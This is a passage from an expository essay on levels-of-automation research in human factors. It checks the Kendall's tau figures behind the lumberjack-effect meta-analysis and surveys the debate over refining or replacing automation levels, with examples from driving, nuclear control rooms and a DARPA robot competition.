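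While the aids worked, the group with the action aid took an average of 20.9 seconds to identify a fault. The groups with the diagnosis aid and the advice aid took 28.3 and 28.5 seconds, which is a tie in the team's coding. The unaided group was slower than all three. The two rankings are therefore as follows:

| Condition | Rank by degree of automation | Rank by routine performance |
|---|---|---|
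| Manual | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis aid | 1 | 2.5 |
| Advice aid | 2 | 2.5 |
| Action aid | 3 | 4 |

Four conditions make six pairs. In five of them, the condition with more automation also has the better performance. The remaining pair, the diagnosis aid and the advice aid, is tied on performance. No pair runs the other way. The version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties is

τ = (C − D) / √((N − T₁)(N − T₂)),

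where N is the number of pairs, C the number on which the rankings agree, D the number on which they disagree, T₁ the number of ties in the degree of automation and T₂ the number of ties in the outcome. Here τ = (5 − 0) / √(6 × 5) = .913, which matches the value in the meta-analysis.

The calculation for return-to-manual performance includes only the three groups that lost an aid, so there are three pairs. Students who had used the action aid controlled the oxygen level less well than the other two groups, which tied. That gives τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −.816, which again matches.

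Manzey and colleagues described the indications of harm as weak, despite a correlation of −.816. That correlation is a Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently the ranks line up but not the size of the differences. The loss appeared in only one of their three measures, how long oxygen was out of range. The percentage of correct diagnoses showed no significant change, and the students identified faults faster in the fifth block than in the first, probably because they had practised.

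τ also doesn't show where in the ordering a loss occurs. Suppose the students with the diagnosis aid had coped well after losing it, and those with the advice aid and the action aid had done equally badly. In two of the three pairs, the students with more automation would still have done worse, and the third pair would still be a tie, so τ would again be −.816. But a designer would draw a different lesson, because the harm would begin with advice, not with automatic action.

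The situation awareness value for this experiment shows another weakness of the coding. Near the end of the aided blocks, the aids gave a wrong diagnosis. It was followed by 43% of students with the diagnosis aid, 50% with the advice aid and 36% with the action aid, and these differences were not significant. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 students identified the same fault correctly. If the unaided group ranks first and the three aided groups tie, τ is −3 / √(6 × 3), or −.707, which is the value in the meta-analysis. This strong negative correlation between degree of automation and situation awareness comes entirely from the contrast between having an aid and having none, as degree made no detectable difference among the three aids.

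### The pooled results

The table below lists the main averages, with the number of experiments whose values were below, at and above zero. A positive value for workload means that people with more automation reported a higher workload.

| Outcome | Experiments | Mean tau | Below / at / above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .51 | 1 / 3 / 12 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | 5 / 2 / 2 |
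| Routine performance on secondary tasks | 8 | .29 | 0 / 5 / 3 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | 6 / 4 / 2 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | 5 / 4 / 2 |

Participants did secondary tasks alongside the main one, and doing them well suggests that the main task left some attention free. The mean for secondary tasks is .291, as shown in the meta-analysis's table, and the .03 in its text is a misprint. Three experiments also measured secondary tasks after the automation had failed, and all three have a value of zero.

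The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. Twelve of 16 experiments point in that direction, and the observed mean would be very unlikely if there were no effect (p < .001). It is also the least surprising, since people seldom build automation that makes routine work worse.

The evidence on failures is weaker. The mean of −.34 comes from nine experiments whose values run from −1 to +.33. It is significant at p = .03 in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test, which allows for an effect in either direction, would give about .06. Comparisons within experiments give better support for the lumberjack effect. Eight of the experiments have values in the table for both routine and return-to-manual performance. The routine value is higher in seven of them, and both values are zero in the eighth.

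The workload result is weaker still. The table lists p = .056, but the t value beside it, −1.284 for twelve experiments, corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11. Two experiments also have strongly positive values, .80 and .91, meaning people reported more workload with more automation. This inconsistency also matters for the explanation of the lumberjack effect, which starts from reduced workload. The team called for further research on it.

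The result for situation awareness is right at the conventional significance threshold (p = .049). Two experiments with a large gap between routine and return-to-manual performance also had clear losses of awareness, which the team took as support for the idea that lost awareness causes the bad recoveries. But in one of them, the life-support experiment, the loss was between aided and unaided students and did not increase with the degree of automation. The experiment with the widest gap, +1 in routine work and −1 after a breakdown, has a situation awareness value of zero.

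The team nevertheless considered the lumberjack hypothesis "fairly conclusively" confirmed. They also argued against the advice, common since the 1990s, that a medium degree of automation is best, because in their view every increase in automation seems to add some risk after a breakdown. That view is hard to reconcile with the life-support experiment, in which moving from diagnosis to advice brought no detectable loss. Manzey and colleagues had concluded from that experiment that medium levels have an advantage where people need to keep up their manual skills.

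### A boundary between analysis and action

The team then looked for conditions under which the trade-off was larger. They detected no effect of the participants' expertise, the number of tasks participants did at once or the design of the display, although they warned that they had too few experiments to rule out an effect of displays. The trade-off did seem to depend on whether the automation only helped people understand the situation or also helped them choose and carry out an action.

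Six of the 18 experiments compared conditions on the two sides of this line. In these six, the team reported a mean correlation of +.68 with routine performance and −.90 with return-to-manual performance, compared with +.51 and −.34 across all the experiments. Crossing the line therefore appeared to make the harm from breakdowns far greater. The team explained this by the generation effect, the finding that people remember things better if they have produced them themselves. On this account, operators who have to choose the actions keep a grasp of the situation that helps when the automation breaks down, while those who only receive recommendations may not.

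The figure of −.90 is based on only two of the six experiments, because the table has no value for return-to-manual performance for the other four. The values are −.816 for the life-support experiment and −1 for an experiment on sleep loss that the same three researchers published in 2011, and their mean is −.908. The routine figure is also slightly off. The table's values for the six experiments average .74, not .68, but that error makes the team's claim look weaker, not stronger.

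On the evidence of these two experiments, the boundary at which automation begins to harm return-to-manual performance could just as well lie between advising and acting as between analysis and selection, and the life-support result favours the former. The life-support students who had received advice recovered as well as those who had received only a diagnosis, and performance suffered only in the group whose aid had carried out the actions. The sleep-loss experiment used the same simulation but compared only a diagnosis aid with an action aid. Its participants had particular trouble after losing the action aid at night, when they had been awake for more than 20 hours. Because it did not test an aid that gives advice and leaves the operator to act, it cannot show on which side of that step the harm begins.

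The evidence for the claimed boundary is stronger when the automation gives wrong advice than when it breaks down. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots flew a simulator through icing, which calls for different responses depending on whether it affects the wings or the tail. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also told them what to do. Wrong information from either aid made the pilots' decisions worse, but it did more damage when the aid also recommended the response. In a study of military command decisions, bad advice also did the most damage when the aid recommended one specific choice. Neither experiment has a return-to-manual value in the meta-analysis, so neither contributes to the −.90.

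The team recommended that designers keep people involved to some extent in both choosing actions and carrying them out where recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern. The life-support experiment supports keeping people involved in carrying out actions, but the return-to-manual data provide almost no evidence on whether they also need to do the choosing. That second question is the more important one for a hospital that wants software to recommend treatments but expects doctors and nurses to give them.

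### Limits of a ranking

The team acknowledged several of these weaknesses. They had few experiments, and because both the degree of automation and the outcomes were ranks, they could not say whether performance falls steadily as automation increases or suddenly at one point. They also could not resolve a trade-off between a later stage and a higher level. They called for controlled experiments that might eventually support a scale with meaningful distances between its points, and regarded ranks as the only way to summarize the results quantitatively in the meantime.

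They also thought their coding might have hidden real effects. An experiment with few participants can easily miss a difference, and the coding then records a tie, as if the two conditions were equally good. This could have pulled the averages towards zero. But the coding also counts small and large significant differences the same, so the averages do not set a lower limit on the size of the effect.

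Another problem is that students took part in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the lumberjack effect among expert operators in a full-scale simulator, and reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) that it was absent. In their reply the same year, Wickens and colleagues called the lack of studies with real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback of the meta-analysis, and left open whether the effect applies in such settings.

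## The case for keeping levels and refining them

David Kaber, who devised the ten levels of 1999 with Mica Endsley, argued that experiments disagree about the effects of automation because researchers have described the levels in too little detail, not because the idea of levels is wrong. His article "Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling" opened a 2018 special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* and was followed by replies from other researchers. Wickens and Endsley defended levels but wanted changes of their own. Sheridan doubted that deciding what to automate could become a science.

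### What the frameworks presume

Kaber's subtitle refers to "presumptive aspects" of the frameworks, meaning the parts that assume how people will behave at each level rather than describe how they have behaved.

In driving automation, the driver's job on paper can differ from what drivers are willing to do. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), a standard from an association of vehicle engineers, has six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, quote its definition of level 2, in which the car steers and controls its speed while the driver "supervises the driving automation system and intervenes as necessary". They also cite a survey of 1,212 owners of automated vehicles. So many were willing to do other things or look away from the road that the surveyors suspected these owners did not understand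 that they still had to pay attention.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, summarised much of Kaber's reasoning in order to answer it, and Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, restated his proposal in a talk. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The frameworks divide the work between person and machine at each level. Researchers then use theories of how people process information to predict the effect on performance, workload and situation awareness.
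2. In experiments, people's responses to the levels are inconsistent from one study to the next.
3. Theories of information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems do. Other influences, such as trust and teamwork, probably matter too.
4. If researchers cannot connect what they observe at each level to the theoretical descriptions, those descriptions are of little use to designers.
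5. Researchers should therefore observe how people respond to different levels, in conditions closer to real work, and build more detailed frameworks from what they find.

*Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) supports the claim about inconsistent responses. It reports that motivation, emotion and preferences all influence results, and infers that a higher level of automation does not always reduce workload or improve performance. This also complicates Kaber's remedy, because a description of the average driver's response may fit few drivers.

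Kaber wanted to repair the levels instead of discarding them because he found them handy and thought that human factors researchers had nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning rejected both reasons and the proposal to repair the levels. Kaber also cited SAE's adoption of levels as evidence of their usefulness. That decision shows that carmakers and regulators wanted a common vocabulary, but it doesn't show that the levels predict anything about drivers. Kaber himself called the standard a social construct.

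### A fuller description of level 3

Kaber illustrated his idea with the 2014 edition of SAE's levels. At level 3, "conditional automation", the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person has to take over when prompted. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber's version of this level gives the person more to do than SAE's does in navigating, watching the surroundings, monitoring the system and intervening.

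As Kaber explained in his talk, the purpose of the extra detail was to make clear how the division of work affects performance, workload and situation awareness, in normal conditions and outside them. Suppose a level 3 car is driving along a motorway and comes to a lane closure that it cannot handle. A description on Kaber's plan would have to answer questions like these:

| | While the car copes | At the lane closure |
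|---|---|---|
| Performance | How well do the car and the driver keep to a safe course? | How soon does the driver take over, and how well does the driver steer? |
| Workload | How much effort does watching the road and the car require? | Can the driver handle the sudden increase in work? |
| Situation awareness | Does the driver know what the surrounding traffic is doing? | Has the driver noticed the closure, and the lorry in the next lane? |

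The definition of level 3 answers none of these questions. Somebody has to watch people drive.

It is less clear whether Kaber meant that drivers of level 3 cars already do the extra work of watching the road without being asked, or that designers should give them this work. Researchers could check the first claim by filming drivers. The second would be a new division of labour, and researchers would have to measure its effects separately.

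Researchers also have to keep the observed responses out of the definition of the level. If they defined level 3 partly by drivers taking over within eight seconds, a car whose drivers took twenty seconds would not count as level 3, and no observation could prove the eight-second figure wrong.

Attention to behaviour can still improve a taxonomy. In *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) examined what happens at level 3 after the car asks the person to take over. SAE expects the person to respond, and the automation disengages an appropriate time after the request. But a person who is asleep or confused may not respond, and then nobody is driving. They concluded that SAE's list lacks at least one important level, and proposed two ways to resolve the problem.

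People's responses may also change as they get used to a system. In his talk, Kaber sorted road hazards by how complex a response they require. Early automation handles the simple hazards, which are the most frequent. Drivers must still handle moderate hazards, although engineers want to automate those responses next. Neither people nor cars can manage the most complex hazards. Kaber warned that drivers might lose the skill to handle moderate hazards before cars could take over. He based this on the history of computerised airliner cockpits rather than on measurements of drivers. If he is right, a description that fits people in their first month with a car may be wrong about them two years later.

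### Wickens's simpler and richer model

Wickens proposed a different repair in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), which appeared online before the special issue. He defended the trade-off model, in which a higher degree of automation helps in routine work and hurts after a failure. He argued that both simplifying and elaborating this model could meet some of Kaber's concerns about its use in design. Kaber later summarised Wickens as arguing that the changes were needed to explain discontinuities in how people respond, meaning points where responses jump or stop changing as automation continues to increase.

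In the life-support experiment, only the group with the action aid stood out among the students with aids. A simpler model with two categories, aids that inform or advise and aids that act, would therefore predict the results as well as a model with three.

A simplification can also merge the wrong levels. The 2014 meta-analysis had already divided the stages into two groups, with advice and action in the same group. If the life-support result is typical, a designer who relied on that grouping would give up a useful advice aid to avoid a harm that only the action aid causes.

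Elaboration means adding influences other than stage and level. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gave a NASA audience the example of transparency, which is how much a system shows people about what it is doing and why. He presented a computer model of complacency and an experiment on the benefits of transparency in an imperfect aid for keeping aircraft apart. Suppose two such aids both recommend that an aircraft climb, but only one displays the predicted paths behind its advice. The two have the same degree of automation, but a controller who can see the paths is more likely to notice if one of them is wrong.

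Merging levels puts more experiments into each category, but each factor added to the model divides them again. The 2014 meta-analysis had nine experiments on return-to-manual performance. If researchers sorted them into two categories of automation and then by whether the system was transparent, the four groups would average just over two experiments each. A model with more factors may describe people better but take many years to test.

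### Endsley's wider set of choices

Endsley titled her 2018 contribution to the special issue "Level of automation forms a key aspect of autonomy design". In a talk that year, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, she presented level of automation as one of several choices in a broader model of how people oversee autonomous systems.

An unmanned aircraft searching a valley for a missing walker illustrates the other choices. Its designers decide which functions to automate, how much to automate each one, and when the level should change during the flight. They also decide how many functions the automation covers, which Endsley calls its span of control. They choose the granularity of control, which is how finely the operator has to break a task down when giving instructions. An operator might fly the aircraft by hand, program its movements, call up a prepared search pattern, or give it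 the goal of searching the valley. Robustness is the range of conditions the automation can sense, interpret and handle, such as fog or gusts of wind.

The display matters too. It should make clear what the automation is doing and what it will do next, and help the operator take over or hand back control. Two aircraft with the same level of automation for navigation could differ in safety if one switched to manual control without warning and the other gave its operator a minute to prepare.

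Endsley nevertheless kept level of automation near the centre of her account because of what she calls the automation conundrum. As a system gains more automation, and as that automation becomes more reliable and robust, the people overseeing it become less likely to notice critical information and to be able to take over. The lumberjack effect concerns the degree of automation, and Endsley's version adds reliability. If she is right, making automation more reliable will not by itself prepare operators for the failures that remain.

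Endsley cited test figures from California to show that cars still needed such oversight. In 2017, Waymo's cars drove 5,596 miles for each disengagement, when the automation stopped driving. For human drivers, she cited a 2015 figure of 491,641 miles per crash from the American road safety regulator. A disengagement is not a crash, so the figures can't be used to measure how much worse the cars were than people, but they do show that the cars of that time needed somebody ready to drive.

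Kaber wanted each level to come with a detailed account of how people respond to it. Endsley treats the level as one influence on those responses, which has the advantage of letting researchers hold the level constant, change the display, and measure the effect on situation awareness. But trust alone depends on more than a dozen factors, including the system's recent failures, the person's self-confidence and the time available. Endsley did not say in her talk how much each one matters, so a designer could use the model as a checklist without learning whether a better display would make up for a higher level.

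The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) still lists level of automation among the ways to combine people with AI systems, along with the timing and granularity of control and the distribution of authority. Endsley chaired the National Academies committee, so the report is not independent support for her view.

### Sheridan's smaller claim

These proposals all require more of levels than Sheridan expected. In a comment on Kaber's article, quoted by Canellas and Haga, he wrote that levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the American road safety regulator's driving categories as an example of levels that do not suit their context. His statement about design is truer of the 1978 report than of the 2000 model, which he and his co-authors did offer as a basis for design decisions.

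He also doubted that better data would settle the matter. EE World quotes him as saying that a science of function allocation for system design "may be an unachievable objective". He expected the design of large systems to remain "a matter mostly of experience, art, and iterative trial and error".

Levels can still be useful to engineers who work by trial and error. A team that tried letting a car change lanes by itself, and then went back to having the driver approve each change, needs words to record what it did. Levels provide those words, even if nobody can calculate from them how drivers will react to the next car.

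### Prediction, or one theory per system

Kaber's plan for using the refined levels over the life of a product looks much like organised trial and error. Designers would begin with the original levels to find feasible ways of dividing the work. During detailed design, they would use the descriptive levels and predict results from benchmarks or data on earlier systems. Once people were using the product, designers would add the new performance data to the description and use it for later designs.

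Test results from one car could support useful predictions about the next version of that car. If drivers of the current model miss a quiet warning tone, they will probably miss the same tone in a new model with a slightly better camera. Predictions about another maker's car or a control room are much harder, because nobody knows which details of the first system produced the result.

More detail makes the predictions more specific, but they also require more data. The table for level 3 has six questions, so SAE's six levels would need 36 answers. If researchers also distinguished three kinds of driver and four kinds of road, they would need 432. If they left out these distinctions, they might get the same inconsistent results that Kaber complained about.

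Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that anyone could supply so much data, quoting Price's 1985 remark that such data did not exist "and they probably never will". They also warned that adding separate sets of levels for each stage, function or situation could produce a theory of unique cases that gives designers no general predictions. Miller, another contributor to the special issue, objected that dividing interaction into discrete levels loses details that designers need.

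*Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018), a reply that sided with Kaber, called for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and field observation, and described mass data collection as an opportunity. Price may turn out to be wrong about cars, because a large fleet could record enough trips to answer many of the 432 questions. Nuclear control rooms are far fewer and seldom have serious failures, so they could not produce a comparable record. Even for cars, the data would describe only automation already in use, and the answers would go out of date if drivers lost skills as Kaber feared.

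Researchers could test the refined levels by using them to make predictions. Before drivers tried a new car, one team would predict how soon they would take over at a lane closure, using a detailed description based on another maker's cars. A second team would predict this from the SAE level alone, and a third from a simplified model like Wickens's. The extra detail would be worth collecting if the first team's predictions were repeatedly the most accurate for unfamiliar cars. If they were the most accurate only for the cars that had supplied the data, the description would record those cars well but would not help designers with a different one.

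## The case for replacing levels

Kaber blamed the inconsistent experiments on a lack of detail in the descriptions of the levels. In their 2018 reply, Jamieson and Skraaning drew on twenty years of studies in realistic simulators. They suspected that the concept of levels was itself at fault, in which case more detail would not help. Better predictions would answer their main complaint, but would not satisfy critics who object to dividing work between people and machines in the first place. According to EE World, Kaber's article mentions their criticism that levels do not address the right design question.

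### Poor predictions and faulty concepts

The lumberjack effect implies that nuclear operators will lose track of the plant if a computer runs the start-up procedure, but most of the experiments supporting it used students. Jamieson and Skraaning found little sign of the predicted pattern in the few experiments with other participants, and in their own study, licensed nuclear operators had better situation awareness with more automation. They accepted that the predictions might be useful for simple work.

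Jamieson and Skraaning did not expect results from simple work to carry over to a power plant. Citing Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, they held that simple and complex systems differ in kind. In a laboratory task, a fault may change one gauge. In a plant, one closed valve can raise the pressure elsewhere, which starts a second automatic system and sets off alarms in a third. They called such complex systems essentially unpredictable. If so, no other theory could predict their behavior either, which is a reason to test each design rather than look for a better theory. The two researchers recommended roughly this, preferring to build prototypes, try them out in realistic conditions and draw design principles from the results.

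They offered two explanations for the poor predictions. Price doubted that the necessary performance data would ever exist. Jordan wrote in 1963 that function allocation had reached a dead end despite hard work. He thought the likely cause was "faulty concepts" that kept researchers from putting their facts in order, rather than a shortage of facts.

If Price is right, the levels may be sound but nobody will have the numbers to use them, whereas if Jordan is right, the numbers would not help. For example, a plant might record every start-up for ten years, and an analyst might find good and bad start-ups at every level of automation. If the analyst then sorted the records by whether the operators could see what the computer would do next, nearly all the bad start-ups might fall into one group. The plant would have had enough data all along, but sorting it by level would have hidden the pattern.

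Jamieson and Skraaning had no such result, and they did not name a concept that would sort the facts better. They suspected the concepts partly because they saw no systematic flaw in the research methods. But they complained that most of the experiments were done in laboratories with students, and even a good theory might predict control rooms badly if researchers had tested it only on students. They are more cautious in their conclusion than in the rest of the article, calling faulty concepts just as likely a cause as insufficient facts.

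They also exaggerated the age of the theory. They attributed 65 years of imprecise predictions to levels of automation, but they counted from Fitts's 1951 list, which has no levels. When they wrote, the ten-level scale was 40 years old and the four-stage model was 18.

Jamieson and Skraaning's answer to Kaber's claim that human factors had nothing better to offer is more convincing. They said that the lack of a substitute is no reason to keep a failing theory, and that this excuse gets in the way of finding one. A wrong prediction can be worse than none, because a designer who believes that automating the start-up procedure will reduce awareness may leave it manual and lose the improvement that the nuclear operators showed. The argument is weaker against levels as a vocabulary for describing designs, since a vocabulary need not predict anything. However, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that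 some airlines and drilling engineers had also found levels unhelpful in practice.

### Questions from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning also had questions that the research on levels would not have answered even if its predictions had been accurate. Jamieson had worked with colleagues on plans for running highly automated nuclear plants, where a crew would deal with many automatic systems. The team had to decide whether operators should interact with each system separately or with one program that coordinates the rest. It also had to decide whether communicating with the automation should be one operator's job or everyone's, and whether those exchanges should be private or visible to the whole crew. Jamieson and Skraaning found no useful guidance on these questions in the research on levels.

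Two designs can have the same level of automation but present operators with different problems. Suppose a pump that supplies water to the steam generators stops. One automatic controller starts a spare pump, another reduces the reactor's power, and a third adjusts the turbine. If the controllers are separate, the operator receives three messages and must work out that they have one cause. If a program coordinates them, the operator receives one message but may find it harder to notice if the program has misdiagnosed the fault. Each action could be at level 7 in both designs, because the computer acts and then informs the operator. How the crew members coordinate also matters. If the turbine operator tells the program to stop reducing power without telling the reactor operator, the reactor operator may misread the next change on the screen.

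The ten-level scale grades one decision shared by a person and a computer, so it does not settle how a crew should deal with several programs. The complaint is fairer as a criticism of the research, because a researcher who only varies the level and measures performance, workload and awareness will never find out how many programs a crew should talk to. Jamieson and Skraaning saw the same danger in replacing levels with another single idea, such as trust or teamwork.

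### Automation changes the job

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the assumption that the parts of a job stay the same when designers reassign them between people and machines. They argued that automation transforms people's work and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so a division into "who does what" misses automation's real effects. They wanted designers to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

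*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes how anaesthetic teams in heart surgery used new technology to monitor patients on a heart-lung machine. The teams could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if they prepared the display before each operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled and zeroed the channels, assigned them to a window with a fixed scale, and brought that window to the screen. The staff began to call the result the "normal" screen, although somebody had to set it up again every time.

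The four-stage model correctly describes the equipment as automating information acquisition and perhaps some analysis, but it leaves out the work of preparing the screen. The new equipment created that work, so a designer who listed the team's functions beforehand and divided them up would have missed it.

Automation can also change a job without adding any visible tasks. The cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground near Nantucket in 1995 after its satellite receiver lost the signal and switched to estimating the ship's position from speed and heading. In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) reconstructed the accident from the crew's perspective and contrasted automation's usual promises, such as fewer errors and less workload, with its qualitative consequences for work and safety. Officers who rely on a receiver have to judge whether its position is genuine, which takes different knowledge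 from working out a position themselves.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed the 2000 model partly because of such effects, so Dekker and Woods's objection fails if it means that the three believed automation simply substitutes for human work. The objection is stronger against their procedure. A designer who noticed the work of preparing the monitor would count it as workload, but nothing in the procedure's four primary criteria would lead the designer to expect that work.

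Other researchers accept some of the criticism but still want to allocate functions. Lintern, in *Work-focused analysis and design*, found merit in the objections but thought that banishing function allocation could cripple the discipline. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014) recommends making the decision deliberately, before anyone has created the technology and displays. *Function allocation in complex systems* proposes involving more people in it, including those who commission and use the system. These researchers have a point, because somebody has to decide whether a doctor or a program starts a drug, and a designer who refuses to discuss that choice will still make it when building the pump.

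### What the 2008 reply defended

In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel criticised the concepts that researchers use to measure the effects of automation. They regarded situation awareness and similar terms as folk models, everyday ideas that seem to explain behaviour but that no evidence could prove wrong. For example, if an operator misses an alarm and an investigator blames a loss of awareness, the investigator may only have renamed the mistake.

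Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied to Dekker and his co-authors in 2008 by pointing to a large body of experiments on situation awareness, mental workload and trust. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physical signs and people's own reports, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, an operator may know exactly what is wrong with a pump but be unable to repair it, or may restart it by luck without understanding the fault.

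They also defended their 2000 framework, saying the critics had caricatured it as "abracadabra", and pointed out factual and conceptual errors in the critics' description of it. But correcting those errors does not show that levels predict anything, and the evidence that researchers can measure awareness does not show that it falls as automation increases. Jamieson and Skraaning could accept the whole defence of situation awareness and still reject levels, and their own result with nuclear operators depends on awareness being measurable.

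This dispute continues. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) describes the critique of situation awareness as "thoroughly debunked" by the 2008 reply. Two authors had recently cited the critique, and the paper accuses them of cherry-picking. Hollnagel and Dekker had meanwhile renewed their objection to comparing people with machines. They traced the comparison to Fitts, who in their account treated people as fallible components, and argued that systems work only because people vary what they do to make up for gaps in the design.

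### Coactive design

Johnson, Bradshaw, Feltovich and their colleagues tried to turn "getting along together" into an instruction that robot engineers could follow. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, they criticised function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation because all three rely on levels of autonomy. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) then set out a method that starts from interdependence, meaning the relationships that partners in a joint task use to manage where they need each other or could help each other.

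Some of these relationships are "hard", meaning the task cannot succeed without them. For example, a robot that can lift 50 pounds needs help with a heavier box. Others are "soft", meaning the help is optional but useful, as when one person warns another to watch their step or mentions that it has started to rain. A list of who does what would include the lifting but would probably omit the warning. Johnson and colleagues suspected that great teams differ from good ones mainly in how well they manage soft relationships.

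To support such relationships, the designer provides enough of three things:

- Observability means that each partner can see what matters about the other's condition, the task and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that each partner's actions are regular enough for the other to plan around them.
- Directability means that each partner can influence the other, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

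All three apply in both directions, so a robot may also need to observe and direct its operator. Too much information can be as harmful as too little.

The main tool is the interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the task into steps and lists the knowledge, skills and other capacities that each step requires. For every possible arrangement, the designer names one partner as the performer and the rest as supporters, and gives each a colour:

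| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help if the step is to succeed |
| Red | Has none of the capacity | Cannot help |

For example, a yellow performer beside a yellow supporter means that the supporter could help and might prevent mistakes. The designer then decides whether to provide for that help, and works out what the two partners would need to see, expect and be able to change.

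### Planning a robot's footsteps

Johnson and colleagues used the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. Each team had a simulated humanoid robot called Atlas. The operator saw the robot's world only through a computer display, and the network added a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. Reaching the hose required locating it, planning footsteps and walking.

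A designer could begin with the levels from the 2000 list. At level 1, the operator chooses where every footstep lands. At level 4, the robot suggests a path. At level 5, it follows the path if the operator approves, and at level 6 it starts walking unless the operator objects in time. At level 7, it walks and then informs the operator. The designer might choose level 5, hoping the operator will catch a bad path before the robot falls.

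Level 5 could still describe two different displays. One shows the words "path ready" and an approval button, which gives the operator no good reason to approve or refuse. The other draws every planned footstep on a picture of the ground, so the operator can see that the robot is about to step on debris. If the operator can also drag that footstep to a better place, the level becomes hard to state, because the robot has planned eleven steps and the operator has planned one.

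An interdependence analysis of the same walk, with the robot as performer, might look like this. The ratings are illustrative, but those for finding the hose and taking the steps fit Johnson and colleagues' account of their robot.

| Step | Robot as performer | Operator as supporter | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Red: it cannot recognise a hose | Orange: the operator must supply its position | A view of the hose and a way to tell the robot where it is |
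| Plan the footsteps | Yellow: some paths are bad | Yellow: the operator can spot a bad step | A view of the planned steps before the robot moves, and a way to change them |
| Take the steps | Yellow: it sometimes falls | Red: the delay is too long for the operator to help it balance | Walking software that is as reliable as possible |

A designer can tell from the second row which of the two displays is better, because the operator needs to observe the ground, predict where the robot will put its feet, and redirect a foot if necessary. In the third row, the operator's corrections would arrive after the robot had fallen. No display would help with that, so Johnson and colleagues put a large effort into their walking software.

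To find the hose, the operator dragged a virtual hose into position over the video picture. The robot used the virtual hose's position to work out where to stand and to generate footsteps. The virtual hose drifted away from the real one whenever the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong, so the operator could see the error and correct it by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such adjustments over five runs of the task.

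The full analysis would also cover the case where the operator is the performer, placing the footsteps while the robot checks whether its legs can reach them. Where neither partner was completely reliable, Johnson and colleagues often found it useful to support both arrangements, so that one could back up the other.

This method still involves function allocation, since the designer divides the task into steps and names a performer for each. The colours are judgements about what people and machines can do, as the entries in Fitts's list were, but the robot's designer judges one particular machine at one point in its development and must also consider help from the partner who is not performing the step. A supporter of levels could fairly reply that Endsley's wider model, which treats the display as a separate choice, would also distinguish the two versions of level 5. A designer could also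 use the table to develop a footstep planner and then report the planner's level to a regulator.

### How well the alternatives have done

Johnson and colleagues' team beat 25 others to win the competition, scoring 52 out of 60 points. The teams in second and third place scored 39 and 34. Johnson and colleagues called the event an excellent evaluation of different approaches to designing human-machine systems, but it could not separate the effect of a team's approach from the effects of its software and operators. Walking ability may explain part of the result, because most of the lower-placed teams' robots fell more often than the winners'. It is unlikely to explain the winners' whole lead, since their robot and the runner-up's each fell 12 times.

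The team's own trial and error with grasping the hose is more informative, because the robot and the task stayed the same. The engineers first recorded a successful grasp as a script for the robot to replay. The operator had no part in the replay, and the robot could not check its own grip. After many failures, the engineers let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance. This was still not good enough, because the operator could only abort a faulty script, which the team then had to rewrite. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip an action.

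The operator used 50 scripts in the five runs of the hose task and intervened in half of the scripts. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered every time. That is a good record, but Johnson and colleagues give no failure rate for the earlier versions, and the team was also gaining experience. The improvement is also not evidence against levels, because Wickens and his colleagues too would expect an operator who takes part in carrying out actions to recover better than one who only watches.

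Johnson and colleagues cite experimental support from their earlier article, *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (2012), which found that design choices affect performance. That finding is a reason to test each change to a system, but few supporters of levels would deny it. A useful experiment would compare teams designing the same system, some with levels and some with interdependence analysis. Neither Johnson and colleagues nor Jamieson and Skraaning report one. It would be expensive, because a single entry in the robot competition took nine months to prepare. Even with only five teams for each method, the experiment would need ten teams for nine months, and it would cover one robot and a handful of tasks.

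## Do the levels form an ordered scale?

The lumberjack effect is a claim about what happens as automation increases. To test it, researchers must first decide which of two systems is more automated, and that depends on what kind of scale the levels form.

### What each kind of scale allows

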